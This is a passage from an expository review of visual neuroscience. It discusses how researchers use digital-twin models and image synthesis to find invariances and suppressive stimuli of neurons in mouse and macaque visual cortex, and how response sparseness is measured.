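Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, applied the method to the brain, using the same kind of overnight loop as Walker and colleagues. They used a microscope to record calcium signals, an indirect measure of firing, from thousands of excitatory V1 neurons in awake mice. The mice saw 5,100 natural images on the first day and images synthesised with a digital twin on the second. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the twin's predictions for held-out images had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses.

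For each neuron they made one optimal stimulus and 20 "varied exciting inputs", or VEIs. The search began with 20 copies of the optimal stimulus, each with different noise added, and reduced

L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the predicted response to the optimal stimulus, and d is the distance between images in pixels. Once an image reaches 85% of r*, its part of the first term is zero and a stronger response brings no further benefit. The search then has a reason only to make the images more different. Brightness and contrast stayed fixed throughout.

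In the animal, the VEIs evoked on average 75% of the response to the optimal stimulus, across 500 neurons in eight mice. The shortfall from the predicted 85% is modest but statistically clear. In two further mice, Ding and colleagues showed ten VEIs per neuron 20 times each to examine the images individually. They estimated that a single VEI typically evoked between 64% and 73% of the optimal response, so "equally well" is only an approximation.

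A neuron with no special invariance would still respond to images close enough to its optimal stimulus. To test whether this explained the responses to the VEIs, Ding and colleagues made two sets of control images, all closer in pixels to the optimal stimulus than any VEI. They created one set by changing the optimal stimulus in random directions and used patches of natural photographs for the other. Across 318 neurons, the randomly changed images evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the natural patches evoked 63%. The VEIs drove the neurons more strongly despite being further from the optimal stimulus, so the model had found particular directions in which the image can change while the response stays high.

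Mice have poor eyesight, so the VEIs might have looked alike to them. Ding and colleagues therefore took two VEIs for each of 149 neurons and trained a classifier to identify which one the mouse was seeing, using the activity of the recorded V1 population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the images therefore reaches the cortex, even though one neuron responds to both. This result doesn't show whether the mouse could act on the difference.

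They summarised each neuron with a diversity index,

D = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple),

where d is the average distance between the neuron's VEIs, and the other two values are the same average for ideal simple and complex cells. An ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell 1. The 10,228 mouse neurons formed a continuous spread with the simulated cells at its two ends. The index measures how much a neuron's good images differ, but not in what way, and many of the neurons in the middle were not halfway between simple and complex.

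### Receptive fields with a fixed part and a shifting part

Some neurons had 20 nearly identical VEIs, like a simple cell, and a small group had Gabor patches at many phases, like a complex cell. For others, the VEIs looked like crops from one large texture. In many neurons, the VEIs differed from one another in one part of the receptive field (the region of the screen the neuron responds to) and stayed the same in the rest. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

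To test the description, they built images from it. They marked the pixels that varied most across a neuron's VEIs as the variable part and filled that part with random crops from a texture optimised for it. They kept the optimal stimulus in the rest of the field. For comparison, they also filled the whole field with crops from a texture optimised for the whole field, which should drive the neuron well if it tolerates shifts everywhere. In other versions, they hid or replaced one part at a time.

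| Image shown to the mouse | Response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part kept, texture crops in the variable part | 86% | VEIs |
| Texture crops across the whole field | 31% | VEIs |
| Fixed part hidden | 74% | intact image |
| Variable part hidden | 33% | intact image |
| Fixed part replaced by random natural patches | 55% | intact image |
| Texture replaced by other neurons' textures | 74% | intact image |

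The whole-field textures failed and the two-part images nearly matched the VEIs, which is good evidence for the division. In the remaining rows, the two parts contribute unequally. The variable part supplied most of the drive, but the neuron tolerated changes to its texture fairly well, since another neuron's texture still left three quarters of the response. Putting the wrong pattern in the fixed part lowered the response more than hiding that part did. Smoothed edges left some of each hidden part visible, so the two rows with a hidden part probably understate how much each part matters.

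Ding and colleagues also tested whether the division could be an artefact. Electrode recordings gave similar results to calcium imaging, which argues against blurred signals from neighbouring cells as the cause. Results also agreed between models trained on trials with small eye movements and models trained on trials with large ones. A model in which the fixed pattern and the texture overlapped across the whole field, as they might in a cell partway between simple and complex, reproduced the VEIs less well.

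In about 77% of neurons, the variable part favoured finer detail than the fixed part. Simulated simple and complex cells showed hardly any such difference under the same procedure. This control matters because a fine pattern changes more pixels than a coarse one when it shifts slightly, so the method itself might favour fine detail. The researchers suggest that these neurons help to find the edges of objects whose surface is finer or coarser than the background. In the digital twin, 99% of neurons responded best to an image containing a boundary between two gratings, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single grating. That comparison used only predicted responses, and nobody has yet shown that a mouse uses these neurons to separate objects from their surroundings.

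### Invariance and wiring

If complex cells pool input from simple cells, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, then neurons should on average receive input from neurons less invariant than themselves. Testing this requires knowing both the responses and the wiring of the same cells. The MICrONS dataset has both for one mouse, with recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex and electron microscope images in which researchers can trace the connections.

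Ding and colleagues could not show VEIs to that mouse, so they computed the diversity indices from a digital twin. In three new mice, they checked that a twin trained on the same kind of video clips gave usable results. The twin's VEIs evoked 80% of the optimal response, but its diversity indices correlated only moderately (r = 0.46) with those from a model trained directly on still images.

The analysis covered 19 neurons that send signals to 570 others within the same layers of V1, in 706 connected pairs. The controls were 18,162 pairs in which the sending neuron's axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other cell's dendrite without forming a synapse. The receiving neuron's diversity index was higher than the sender's by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in control pairs (P = 0.04). Among the 19 senders, those with lower indices formed more synapses for the same length of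 contact (rank correlation −0.49, P = 0.03).

Ding and colleagues call this the first evidence for a hierarchy of invariance among individual neurons within one layer. The direction fits the old proposal, but the effect is small. Most of the 0.16 difference also appears in unconnected pairs, because these 19 neurons were less invariant than their neighbours. Only the remaining 0.02 is specific to connected pairs. The receiving neurons and the controls did not differ in average index when compared directly. The result needs repeating on a larger sample, since it comes from 19 senders in one animal and an indirectly estimated index. It also leaves open whether the less invariant inputs produce the greater invariance of the neurons they contact. Testing that would require tracing many inputs to one cell and combining them.

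### Invariance in different networks

Digital twins are accurate enough for this work in only some parts of the brain. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes Stretch-and-Squeeze, a search that needs neither a twin nor a gradient. It starts from a reference image, often the unit's optimal stimulus. Like Xiao and Kreiman's search, it combines an image generator with an evolutionary algorithm, but it scores each candidate image both on how much it differs from the reference at a chosen stage of processing and on how closely the unit's activation matches its activation for the reference. The algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores.

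They applied it to 77 output units of a ResNet-50, each of which stands for a category such as "cup". The network had been adversarially trained, meaning that it had learned from images with small changes calculated to mislead it. When the search maximised the difference in pixels from the optimal stimulus, the resulting images lowered activation by 34% on average, yet they differed from that stimulus more than two ordinary photographs typically differ from each other. Rotating, moving or resizing the optimal stimulus changed fewer pixels, and the most extreme of those changes lowered activation more. An experimenter who tested only these standard changes would have missed the larger changes that lower activation less.

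The changes depended on the stage at which the search measured difference. When it measured difference in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. Using a middle layer changed their texture and colour, and using a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are rough, but a simple classifier could identify from the images which stage the search had used.

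Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognised the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard ResNet-50, whichever stage the search had used. The gap was widest for differences in pixels and narrowed with depth, because recognition fell for the adversarially trained network and rose for the standard one. The images that the adversarially trained network treats as equivalent in its deeper layers show that the features it relies on are only partly similar to those people use. Its optimal stimuli alone would have suggested a closer match, because people classified them about as accurately as natural photographs.

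Two other networks of the same general type, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, showed similar trends when other networks sorted the images. In a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, images from middle and deep layers were about equally recognisable, and more so than those from pixels. A different form of adversarial training also removed the decline with depth. How invariance changes through a network therefore depends on its design and training, so results from one network are a poor guide to another or to the brain. The method has not yet been tried on real neurons, but it gave similar results when the researchers used only a minority of a layer's units, much as an electrode recording samples only some neurons.

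### How much depends on the method

These invariances may partly reflect the researchers' choices. Any set of varied stimuli depends on how they measure the distance between stimuli, what response they count as strong and, in most studies, how they model the neuron.

The threshold matters most for units that have no real invariance. At 85% of the peak, unit A accepts gratings up to 11 degrees from vertical and phases up to 32 degrees from its best one. Lowering the threshold to 50% raises those limits to 24 and 60 degrees without any change in the unit. Unit C accepts every phase at either threshold. A good way to test for invariance is therefore to raise the threshold and see whether the set of accepted stimuli stays large. It also helps to compare neurons with simulated simple cells, as the diversity index does, because a simple cell's tolerance at the same threshold then counts as zero.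 Ding and colleagues chose 85% because lower thresholds added little variety for simulated complex cells. That choice is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible.

The distance measure and the constraints determine which invariances a search can find. Tausani and colleagues found changes of brightness and contrast first when they measured distance in pixels. Ding and colleagues also measured distance in pixels but held brightness and contrast fixed, so their method could not have found those changes. The strength of the reward for diversity also affects which invariances are found. Baroni and colleagues simulated a neuron that was invariant to both phase and orientation, and searched for its invariances with a network that generates a continuous family of images from two adjustable inputs. The inputs controlled phase and orientation at one strength of the reward, but at another, one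 input controlled phase and the other had no effect.

Ding and colleagues tested whether their results depended on their choice of methods, using 97 neurons. They changed the starting images, retrained the model, used a different kind of model and a different method of synthesis, and measured distance by the predicted responses of the neural population instead of by pixels. Each time, a neuron's new VEIs resembled its original ones far more than they resembled another neuron's. The two-part fields are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one procedure. However, all the models learned from the same recordings, so they could share the same errors.

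Showing the images to the animal can reveal only one kind of model error. If the model wrongly predicts a strong response, the recording on the second day will reveal the mistake. If it wrongly predicts a weak response to an image that would drive the neuron well, the researchers will never show that image. The tests in mice therefore confirm that most VEIs work, but not that the set is complete. Twenty images may also leave gaps between them, an argument that Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) make for continuous families in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*.

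In 2018, Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a model of macaque V1, found only the familiar simple and complex cells, and inferred that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances. Bashiri and colleagues later learned a continuous family of images for each of 100 well-predicted macaque V1 neurons. They then moved, rotated and rescaled each family to see how strongly it could drive every other neuron. This comparison separates simple from complex cells even though their optimal stimuli look alike. A simple cell's Gabor patch drives a complex cell fully, but most of a complex cell's family fails to drive a simple cell.

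The 100 neurons fell into five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells. The other three responded to more complicated patterns, and one of them preferred checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them. A second model with a different architecture responded to the image families 89% as strongly as to its own, and every group contained neurons from both monkeys. But Bashiri and colleagues accept that the groups could come from recording artefacts, and they have not shown the images to an animal. For now, the other three groups are a plausible prediction with less support than the two-part fields in mice.

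A last difficulty is that all these methods define invariance by whether the response stays near its peak. Ding and colleagues note that this definition may not suit neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which often fire less when an object changes size or position but keep the same order of responses across objects. For example, a neuron might fire at 60, 40 and 20 spikes per second to three objects, and at 30, 20 and 10 when they are half the size. It would fail an 85% threshold for size invariance, even though its order of preference is the same at both sizes.

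## Suppression: stimuli that lower a unit's response

Researchers test for invariance by searching for images that keep a unit's response near its maximum. Other images can lower the response in two ways. A stimulus may push a neuron's firing below its baseline, as a horizontal grating does to unit D, or it may reduce the response that another stimulus would evoke alone. The second effect appears only when both stimuli are present, so an ordinary tuning curve, measured with one grating at a time, cannot show it.

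### Division by contrast

The standard model of suppression is normalization. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* describes a version in which a stimulus drives a neuron through its receptive field and also activates a pool of other neurons whose receptive fields overlap with the stimulus. The pool's summed activity divides the neuron's response. Because the pool contains neurons with many preferences, a grating of any orientation activates about the same number of them. Modellers therefore usually assume that the divisor is untuned, meaning it depends on the stimulus's contrast but not on its orientation or bar width. Researchers first proposed normalization to explain V1, and *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* notes that they later found it in the olfactory system and the parietal cortex.

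For two overlaid gratings, a simple form of the model is

R = (b + d₁ + d₂) / (1 + (c₁/σ)² + (c₂/σ)²).

Here b is the firing rate during a blank screen, d₁ and d₂ are the excitatory drives from the two gratings, and c₁ and c₂ are the gratings' contrasts. The constant σ is the contrast at which one grating alone makes the divisor equal 2. Each drive also grows with the square of its grating's contrast. Neurons differ in how strongly normalization affects them, so *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* adds a scaling factor to its formula.

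With suitable numbers, this formula reproduces the responses of units A and D. If every grating has a contrast of 1.73σ, the divisor is 4 for one grating and 7 for two. A has a baseline of 0 and receives a drive of 200 from a vertical grating, so it fires at 200/4 = 50 spikes per second. D has a baseline of 20 and receives a drive of 180 from the same grating, so it also fires at (20 + 180)/4 = 50. A horizontal grating drives neither unit, so A stays at 0 and D falls to 20/4 = 5.

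D therefore drops to a quarter of its baseline, although nothing in the formula is specific to horizontal gratings. Any other pattern that has the same contrast and provides no drive would have the same effect. So firing below baseline is not enough to show that a particular feature suppresses a neuron. Some patterns must also suppress it more than others of equal contrast.

### Cross-orientation and surround suppression

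A V1 neuron's response to its preferred grating usually drops when an experimenter overlays a second grating at right angles. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* points out that this drop, called cross-orientation suppression, occurs even though the second grating evokes little or no response alone. In the formula, adding a horizontal grating to a vertical one lowers both A and D from 50 to 200/7, or about 29 spikes per second. If the vertical grating has a fifth of that contrast, adding the horizontal one lowers A from 7 to 2. The proportional drop is larger because the horizontal grating now contributes most of the divisor.

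Neurons in cat V1 behave similarly. According to *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, the response to the pair averaged 11% of the response to the preferred grating alone when that grating had low contrast, and 71% when it had high contrast. *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* describes the strength of the effect as varying "substantially across individual cells".

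The formula describes the fall in firing but not its cause. The original explanation was inhibition between cortical neurons. But the suppression persists when the added grating flickers too fast for cortical neurons to follow, as *Release from Cross-Orientation Suppression Facilitates 3D Shape Perception* notes in reviewing the dispute. One rival explanation is that the neurons of the thalamus that feed V1 saturate at high contrast, so the preferred grating adds less to their output when another grating is present. There is also evidence for a cortical component, and more than one process probably contributes to suppression in V1. In *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) separated a fast form, strongest in the layers that receive input, from a slow form three times stronger in the layers that send output.

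Surround suppression comes from stimuli outside the classical receptive field, which is the region where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. Enlarging an optimal stimulus until it extends into the surrounding region generally reduces the response (Webb, Dhruv and colleagues, 2005, *Early and Late Mechanisms of Surround Suppression in Striate Cortex of Macaque*). According to *The Detection of Orientation Continuity and Discontinuity by Cat V1 Neurons*, the suppression is strongest when the surround has the same orientation as the centre and weaker when the two are at right angles. For example, a neuron that responds to vertical bars in the centre of its field can be suppressed by vertical bars in the surround.

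An untuned divisor cannot produce that pattern, so *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* uses a model in which nearby neurons with similar preferences contribute most to the divisor. Normalization may also be tuned inside the receptive field. The model in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* learned orientation-specific normalization there, and the surround is unlikely to explain this, because enlarging a grating reduced the model's responses by less than 2% on average.

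### Why a search for the peak misses suppressors

When contrast is fixed, an untuned divisor is the same number for every image. Dividing all of a unit's responses by 4, for example, lowers the peak but doesn't move it, so the search returns the same image as it would without normalization.

Suppressors that are specific to a feature can be just as invisible. Suppose a unit has an excitatory filter f and a suppressive filter g, of equal length and at right angles to each other in the space of images. Its response to an image s is

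r = (s · f)² − k (s · g)²,

where k sets the strength of the suppression. If all images have the same energy, the best one is a copy of f for every k, because any part of the image that resembles g uses up energy and also lowers the response. Moving an angle θ around the sphere from f towards g changes the response, as a share of its maximum, to cos²θ − k sin²θ. At 30 degrees this is 75% when k is 0 and zero when k is 3. The suppressor makes the response fall much faster on one side of the peak, but the optimal image looks identical.

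Linear filters are an exception. Light suppresses a simple cell wherever the cell's optimal stimulus has a dark bar, so swapping light and dark in that stimulus gives the one that suppresses the cell most. Anyone who already knows that the cell is linear can work out the most suppressive stimulus from the optimal one.

Surround suppression affects the best size of a stimulus, but the optimal stimulus doesn't show whether a neuron has it either. The search typically returns a small pattern on a grey background. If the total energy is fixed, a neuron that ignores the background would give much the same picture, because any contrast outside the receptive field leaves less for the inside.

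### How a silent baseline hides suppression

Finding the least activating stimulus can reveal suppression only if the neuron would otherwise be firing. The table compares A and D with a version of A in which a second grating causes no suppression.

| Stimulus | A | A without cross-orientation suppression | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Vertical grating | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Horizontal grating | 0 | 0 | 5 |
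| Both gratings overlaid | 29 | 50 | 29 |

(Spikes per second, rounded, at the best phase.)

The two versions of A respond identically to every grating shown alone, because zero divided by any number is still zero and subtraction cannot take a firing rate below zero. Their responses differ only for the overlaid pair. In D, the horizontal grating alone reveals suppression, but it does not show whether the source is an untuned divisor or a specific suppressor.

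To find what suppresses a neuron like A, an experimenter has to present each candidate stimulus together with one that excites the neuron. The exciting stimulus need not be optimal, but it must raise the firing rate enough for a drop to be measurable.

### Suppressive filters in macaque V1

Random stimuli supply such combinations automatically. In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) showed anaesthetised macaques random black and white bars, with a new pattern every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes per neuron. They collected the 160 milliseconds of stimulus before each spike.

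The average of these stretches gives one filter, which is enough for an ideal simple cell. The average fails for a complex cell, because patterns of opposite polarity excite the cell equally and cancel out. Rust and colleagues therefore also analysed the covariance of the stretches, which describes how widely they vary in each direction of stimulus space. If a strong match to some pattern, in either polarity, makes spikes more likely, the stretches before spikes include many strong matches and vary more than the full stimulus set along that pattern's direction. If a strong match makes spikes less likely, most spikes follow weak matches and the stretches vary less. The directions with unusually small variation are the suppressive filters.

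The method found suppressive filters in 41 of 59 neurons. In these neurons, the strongest suppression lowered the response to the strongest excitation by 63% on average. A formula with both a divisive and a subtractive part fitted the responses best, and division was more important in almost all the neurons. That agrees broadly with normalization, except that the suppression was tuned. In neurons that prefer one direction of motion, the suppressive filters mostly preferred the opposite direction.

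Rust and colleagues also tested the result directly in some complex cells by making short films from the recovered filters and overlaying a suppressive film on an excitatory one. In the example they present, adding the suppressive film lowered the response at a given contrast of the excitatory film. The model predicted this drop only when it included the suppressive filters.

The counts are minimums, because weak filters can be detected only when an experiment collects enough spikes. The bars always had the neuron's preferred orientation, so the experiment could not detect suppression by other orientations. The filters describe the neuron's behaviour but do not correspond one-to-one to its inputs.

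Evidence from further along the ventral stream suggests that specific inhibitory neurons may cause some of this selectivity. In *Presumed Inhibitory Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Tamura and colleagues (2004) recorded pairs of adjacent neurons and presumed that a neuron was inhibitory if its spikes preceded a drop in the other's firing. On average, only 10% of several dozen shapes and photographs increased the firing of these neurons, which were about as selective as excitatory ones. The inhibitory neurons and their targets also had less similar preferences than the neurons in excitatory pairs. An image that activates an inhibitory neuron would therefore tend to suppress neighbours that prefer something else. However, spike timing is indirect evidence of a connection, and a few dozen images are too few to determine which features matter.

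### Searching for both extremes

A digital twin allows a much broader search. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for the images that activate each neuron most and least. They used recordings from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, with two monkeys for each area. In each session the monkeys saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images for 120 milliseconds each, plus a smaller test set repeated 20 to 50 times. A grey screen before each sequence provided the baseline.

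The twins combined a network already trained to classify images with a separate output stage for each neuron. The researchers kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions for the test images correlated at about 0.4 or higher with the average recorded responses. That left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

Karantzas and colleagues then split the neurons by skewness, a measure of how lopsided a neuron's responses to many images are. A neuron that responds strongly to a few images and barely to the rest has high skewness. They counted neurons with skewness below 2 as non-sparse. (One sentence of the June 2026 revision mistakenly prints this as ">2".) They chose 2 because it is the skewness of an exponential distribution, which they take as typical of an efficient sparse code, but they stress that the neurons form a continuum. Neurons with higher baselines tended to be less sparse, as units A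 and D would suggest, since a neuron needs a baseline above zero before its responses can spread in both directions.

The researchers used synthesis and screening to find the images that produce the strongest and weakest responses. Synthesis used gradient ascent to raise the twin's predicted response and gradient descent to lower it. For V4, the researchers fixed the amount of coarse and fine detail at the average for natural images, so the search could change only how that detail was arranged. Screening ranked about 1.2 million photographs and, for some analyses, 200,000 computer-rendered scenes of textured objects. All images used within a visual area had the same energy, so a plain grey image could not be selected for producing the weakest response.

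For non-sparse neurons, both methods produced recognisable patterns in the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. In V1, the two kinds of image differed in several properties at once, such as orientation, phase, size and fineness of detail, so the least activating images were not simply gratings at right angles to the preferred one. In V4, the least activating images contained particular contours, colours or textures.

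To check that these patterns were not just subjective, Karantzas and colleagues used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. They compared each neuron's ten most activating images with one another and with random images, then did the same for its ten least activating images. In V4, the images within each set were more alike than chance for all 168 non-sparse neurons. In V1, this was true of the most activating images for 293 of 315 neurons and of the least activating images for 281. If suppression were completely untuned, any image with enough contrast and none of the preferred feature would suppress the neuron equally well, and the least activating images should look like a random mixture.

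The researchers also simulated a textbook simple cell and complex cell from the same Gabor patch and showed both 200,000 images. The simple cell's least activating images had its preferred orientation but a shifted phase, as expected of a linear filter. The complex cell's least activating images had no common pattern, since its response is close to zero for any image that lacks the bars it prefers. Neither result matches the varied suppressors in the recorded neurons, which rules out the two simplest models. But the simulation included no suppressive filters of the kind that Rust and colleagues had found, so the mismatch doesn't show that explaining V1 requires a new kind of suppression.

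### Testing the predicted suppressors

Karantzas and colleagues used the test images to check the twin's predictions against recorded firing. For each neuron, they took the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked where the recorded responses to those images ranked. For non-sparse neurons, the predictions held for both, and the image with the lowest prediction was associated with firing below baseline. For sparse neurons, the twin identified images that evoked strong responses but was close to chance at identifying those that evoked the weakest, since nearly all the responses lie near baseline and there is little to rank.

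This is the most direct evidence in the study that the suppression is real, but it covers only 75 images in V1 and 150 in V4. The least activating of 75 images probably suppresses a unit much less than the least activating of a million would.

The researchers checked the more extreme images with a second model. For V1, it had the same design as the first model but different starting weights. For V4, it had a different design, because the first V4 model used a fixed network and retraining it would not have provided an independent check. The second models ranked the most activating images near the top of 200,000 others and the least activating ones near the bottom, so the images are unlikely to be quirks of one network. But both models were trained on the same recordings, and the researchers did not show the selected suppressors to the animals in this study.

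### How much the second image adds

If a neuron has both a preferred and a suppressive feature, its response to a new image should depend on the image's resemblance to each. Karantzas and colleagues gave each of about 200,000 images two coordinates for every V4 neuron: its DreamSim similarity to the neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. They then fitted a flat surface to the twin's predicted responses, so that

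predicted response ≈ a + b₁ × (similarity to the most activating image) + b₂ × (similarity to the least activating image).

With the most and least activating images as reference points, this explained on average 23% of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. With two random images instead, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. For non-sparse neurons, the fit got significantly worse when either the most or the least activating image was replaced with a random one. For sparse neurons, it got significantly worse only when the most activating image was replaced.

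The least activating image thus carries information about non-sparse neurons that the optimal stimulus lacks. The paper goes further and describes activity as varying "approximately linearly" along an axis between the two features, which is generous for a fit that leaves 77% of the variance unexplained. DreamSim may miss features that matter to V4, which would weaken the measured fit, and the fit in V1 was worse even though the V1 twins were more accurate. But neural noise can't account for the unexplained variance, because the percentages describe a model's predictions, which contain none of a real neuron's noise.

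A neuron's most and least activating images had no consistent relation to each other, but images that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another. One neuron's least activating images were more likely than random images to evoke either very strong or very weak responses in the area's other neurons. This was also true when the images came from one monkey's neurons and the predicted responses from the other's.

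The researchers found the same pattern in mice. They recorded from 598 neurons in V1, 350 in the lateromedial area and 126 in the laterointermediate area, two regions beside V1 that help represent objects. Twins for 999 of the 1,074 neurons were accurate enough to include. When they screened 200,000 images, non-sparse neurons, whose baselines tended to be higher, showed coherent patterns at both extremes. Separately, *A tale of two tails* (Gondur and colleagues, 2026) reports responses spread in both directions in macaque V4.

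### The reviewers' objections

The eLife reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* were favourable but pointed out several limitations. Only 52% of the V4 neurons passed the threshold for prediction accuracy, against 98% in V1, and one reviewer thought this exclusion was large enough to cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that V4 tuning is more complex and that their models ignored the wider scene and the preceding images. They added that restricting the analysis to well-predicted neurons protects the conclusions. That is true for conclusions about those neurons, but it leaves open how common this kind of suppression is in V4 as a whole. Accuracy correlated only weakly with skewness, so the threshold probably didn't favour non-sparse neurons by much.

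The same reviewer questioned whether images with equal energy also have equal contrast. They would for a linear neuron, but other neurons also respond to how the contrast is arranged. The researchers agreed and now state that they cannot entirely exclude effects of contrast, particularly on suppression. This possibility makes it harder to distinguish suppression by specific features from normalization. An image whose detail strongly activates the normalization pool could suppress many neurons, even if the pool has no orientation preference. If that were the whole explanation, neurons in an area should largely share their least activating images. Some did, but others had different ones, so contrast may account for part of the suppression but probably not all of it.

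The reviewer also questioned the study's novelty, noting that researchers already knew of tuned suppression by natural images and complex objects. The reviewer suggested citing Tamura and colleagues and doubted that the term "dual feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. The study's team added the citation and argued that their broader claim is new, namely that neurons in an area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a common set. The objection is fair about the existence of tuned suppression, which Rust and colleagues had shown in V1 two decades earlier. The newer study's contribution is to identify suppressive images for hundreds of neurons and compare them across neurons, areas and species.

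The reviewer also observed that the responses to the large screened set are unvalidated predictions, and that tuned suppression should already be visible in the recorded responses to thousands of images. In reply, the researchers described uses of a twin, such as screening a million images and checking one model against another. They revised the text but added no analyses. The journal nevertheless changed its description of the advance from "important" in its first assessment to "fundamental" in the revised one.

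Recording from the same neurons while showing them their predicted suppressors would settle much of this for non-sparse neurons. It would not be enough for the sparse ones, which made up 128 of the 443 neurons in V1 and 37 of the 205 in V4, because many of them fire so little at baseline that even a strong suppressor shown alone would have almost no visible effect. For these neurons, experimenters would have to show suppressors on top of an exciting image, and use such combinations from the start when searching for the suppressors.

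## The response distribution: how a unit answers everything else

A unit's optimal stimulus and its strongest suppressor produce the extremes of its response range, and nearly every other stimulus produces a response between them. The response distribution shows how often a unit gives each size of response over a large set of stimuli. Units with the same optimal stimulus can have very different distributions. One may stay silent for almost all other stimuli, while another fires at an intermediate rate to most of them.

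### Two measures of a distribution's shape

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues used skewness to separate sparse from non-sparse neurons. To calculate it, subtract the mean response from each response, cube the differences, average them, and divide by the cube of the standard deviation s:

skewness = mean of (r − r̄)³ / s³.

Cubing keeps the sign of each difference and gives large differences much more weight. A few very strong responses therefore make the skewness positive, and a few very weak ones make it negative. Any symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0.

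The Treves-Rolls measure of sparseness, named after two neuroscientists, divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²).

Suppose a unit gives a response of 100 to one of ten images and 0 to the other nine. Its mean response is 10, which squares to 100, and the mean of its squared responses is 1,000. Dividing the first by the second gives an a of 0.1. Another unit responds to the same images with 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10. Its mean is 55, which squares to 3,025, and the mean of its squares is 3,850, so a is about 0.79. Both units respond most strongly to the same image, and their responses to it are equal. If a unit either fires at one fixed rate or stays silent, a equals the fraction of stimuli that make it fire.

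The lowest value of a is 1/N for N stimuli, so researchers often rescale it. *Neuronal Population Activity in Macaque Visual Cortices Dynamically Changes through Repeated Fixations* uses (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N). *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance* explains that this version is 0 when a neuron fires equally to every stimulus and 1 when it fires to only one. A sparse neuron therefore has a low value of a but a high rescaled score. The table adds two more units with the same best image.

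| Unit | Responses to ten images | a | Rescaled | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image only | 100, then 0 nine times | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| Graded | 100, 90, 80 … 10 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Raised floor | 100, then 50 nine times | 0.93 | 0.08 | 2.67 |
| Two tails | 100, then 50 eight times, then 0 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0 |

Raising the floor from 0 to 50 moves the Treves-Rolls measure, a, from 0.10 to 0.93 but leaves the skewness at 2.67. Like circular variance, a therefore depends on how the experimenter treats the baseline. Skewness, however, fails to distinguish the graded unit from the two-tailed unit. Both score 0, although the graded unit spreads its responses evenly and the two-tailed unit responds identically to eight images out of ten. A skewness near 0 shows that a distribution is balanced, but not that it has two distinct tails.

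Both measures describe one neuron's responses to many stimuli. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* distinguishes this single-neuron selectivity from population sparseness, which describes many neurons' responses to one stimulus.

### Selective neurons and untested stimuli

A neuron may have better stimuli than any it has been shown, even if it looks selective because it responds to only one image out of ten. If an experimenter tests N randomly chosen stimuli and no responses tie, the chance that the next random stimulus evokes a stronger response than all of them is 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 stimuli is equally likely to be the best. After 100 pictures, that chance is about 1%, so among 10,000 further pictures, about 99 on average would evoke a stronger response than the best of the first 100.

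In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and supports memory, in patients with epilepsy. Some neurons fired to various pictures of one famous person and to almost nothing else in the session. The best known responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Such cells resemble "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one person or object. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. The selectivity is not always perfect. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the finding that a neuron responding to Oprah Winfrey's face and name also fired, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

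In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated how many items such a cell responds to, using 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They counted a response if firing rose at least five standard deviations above baseline and included at least two spikes. They assumed that every neuron responds to the same fraction of the items a person knows, and calculated how likely the recordings would be for different fractions. Their best estimate was 0.54%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

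Sessions averaging 88 pictures would rarely reveal that a neuron responds to more than one item. A neuron that responds to 0.54% of items has a 62% chance of responding to none of 88 pictures, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to more. Nearly four fifths of the neurons that respond at all would therefore respond to a single picture and look like grandmother cells, although each would also respond to dozens of other stimuli that were not shown.

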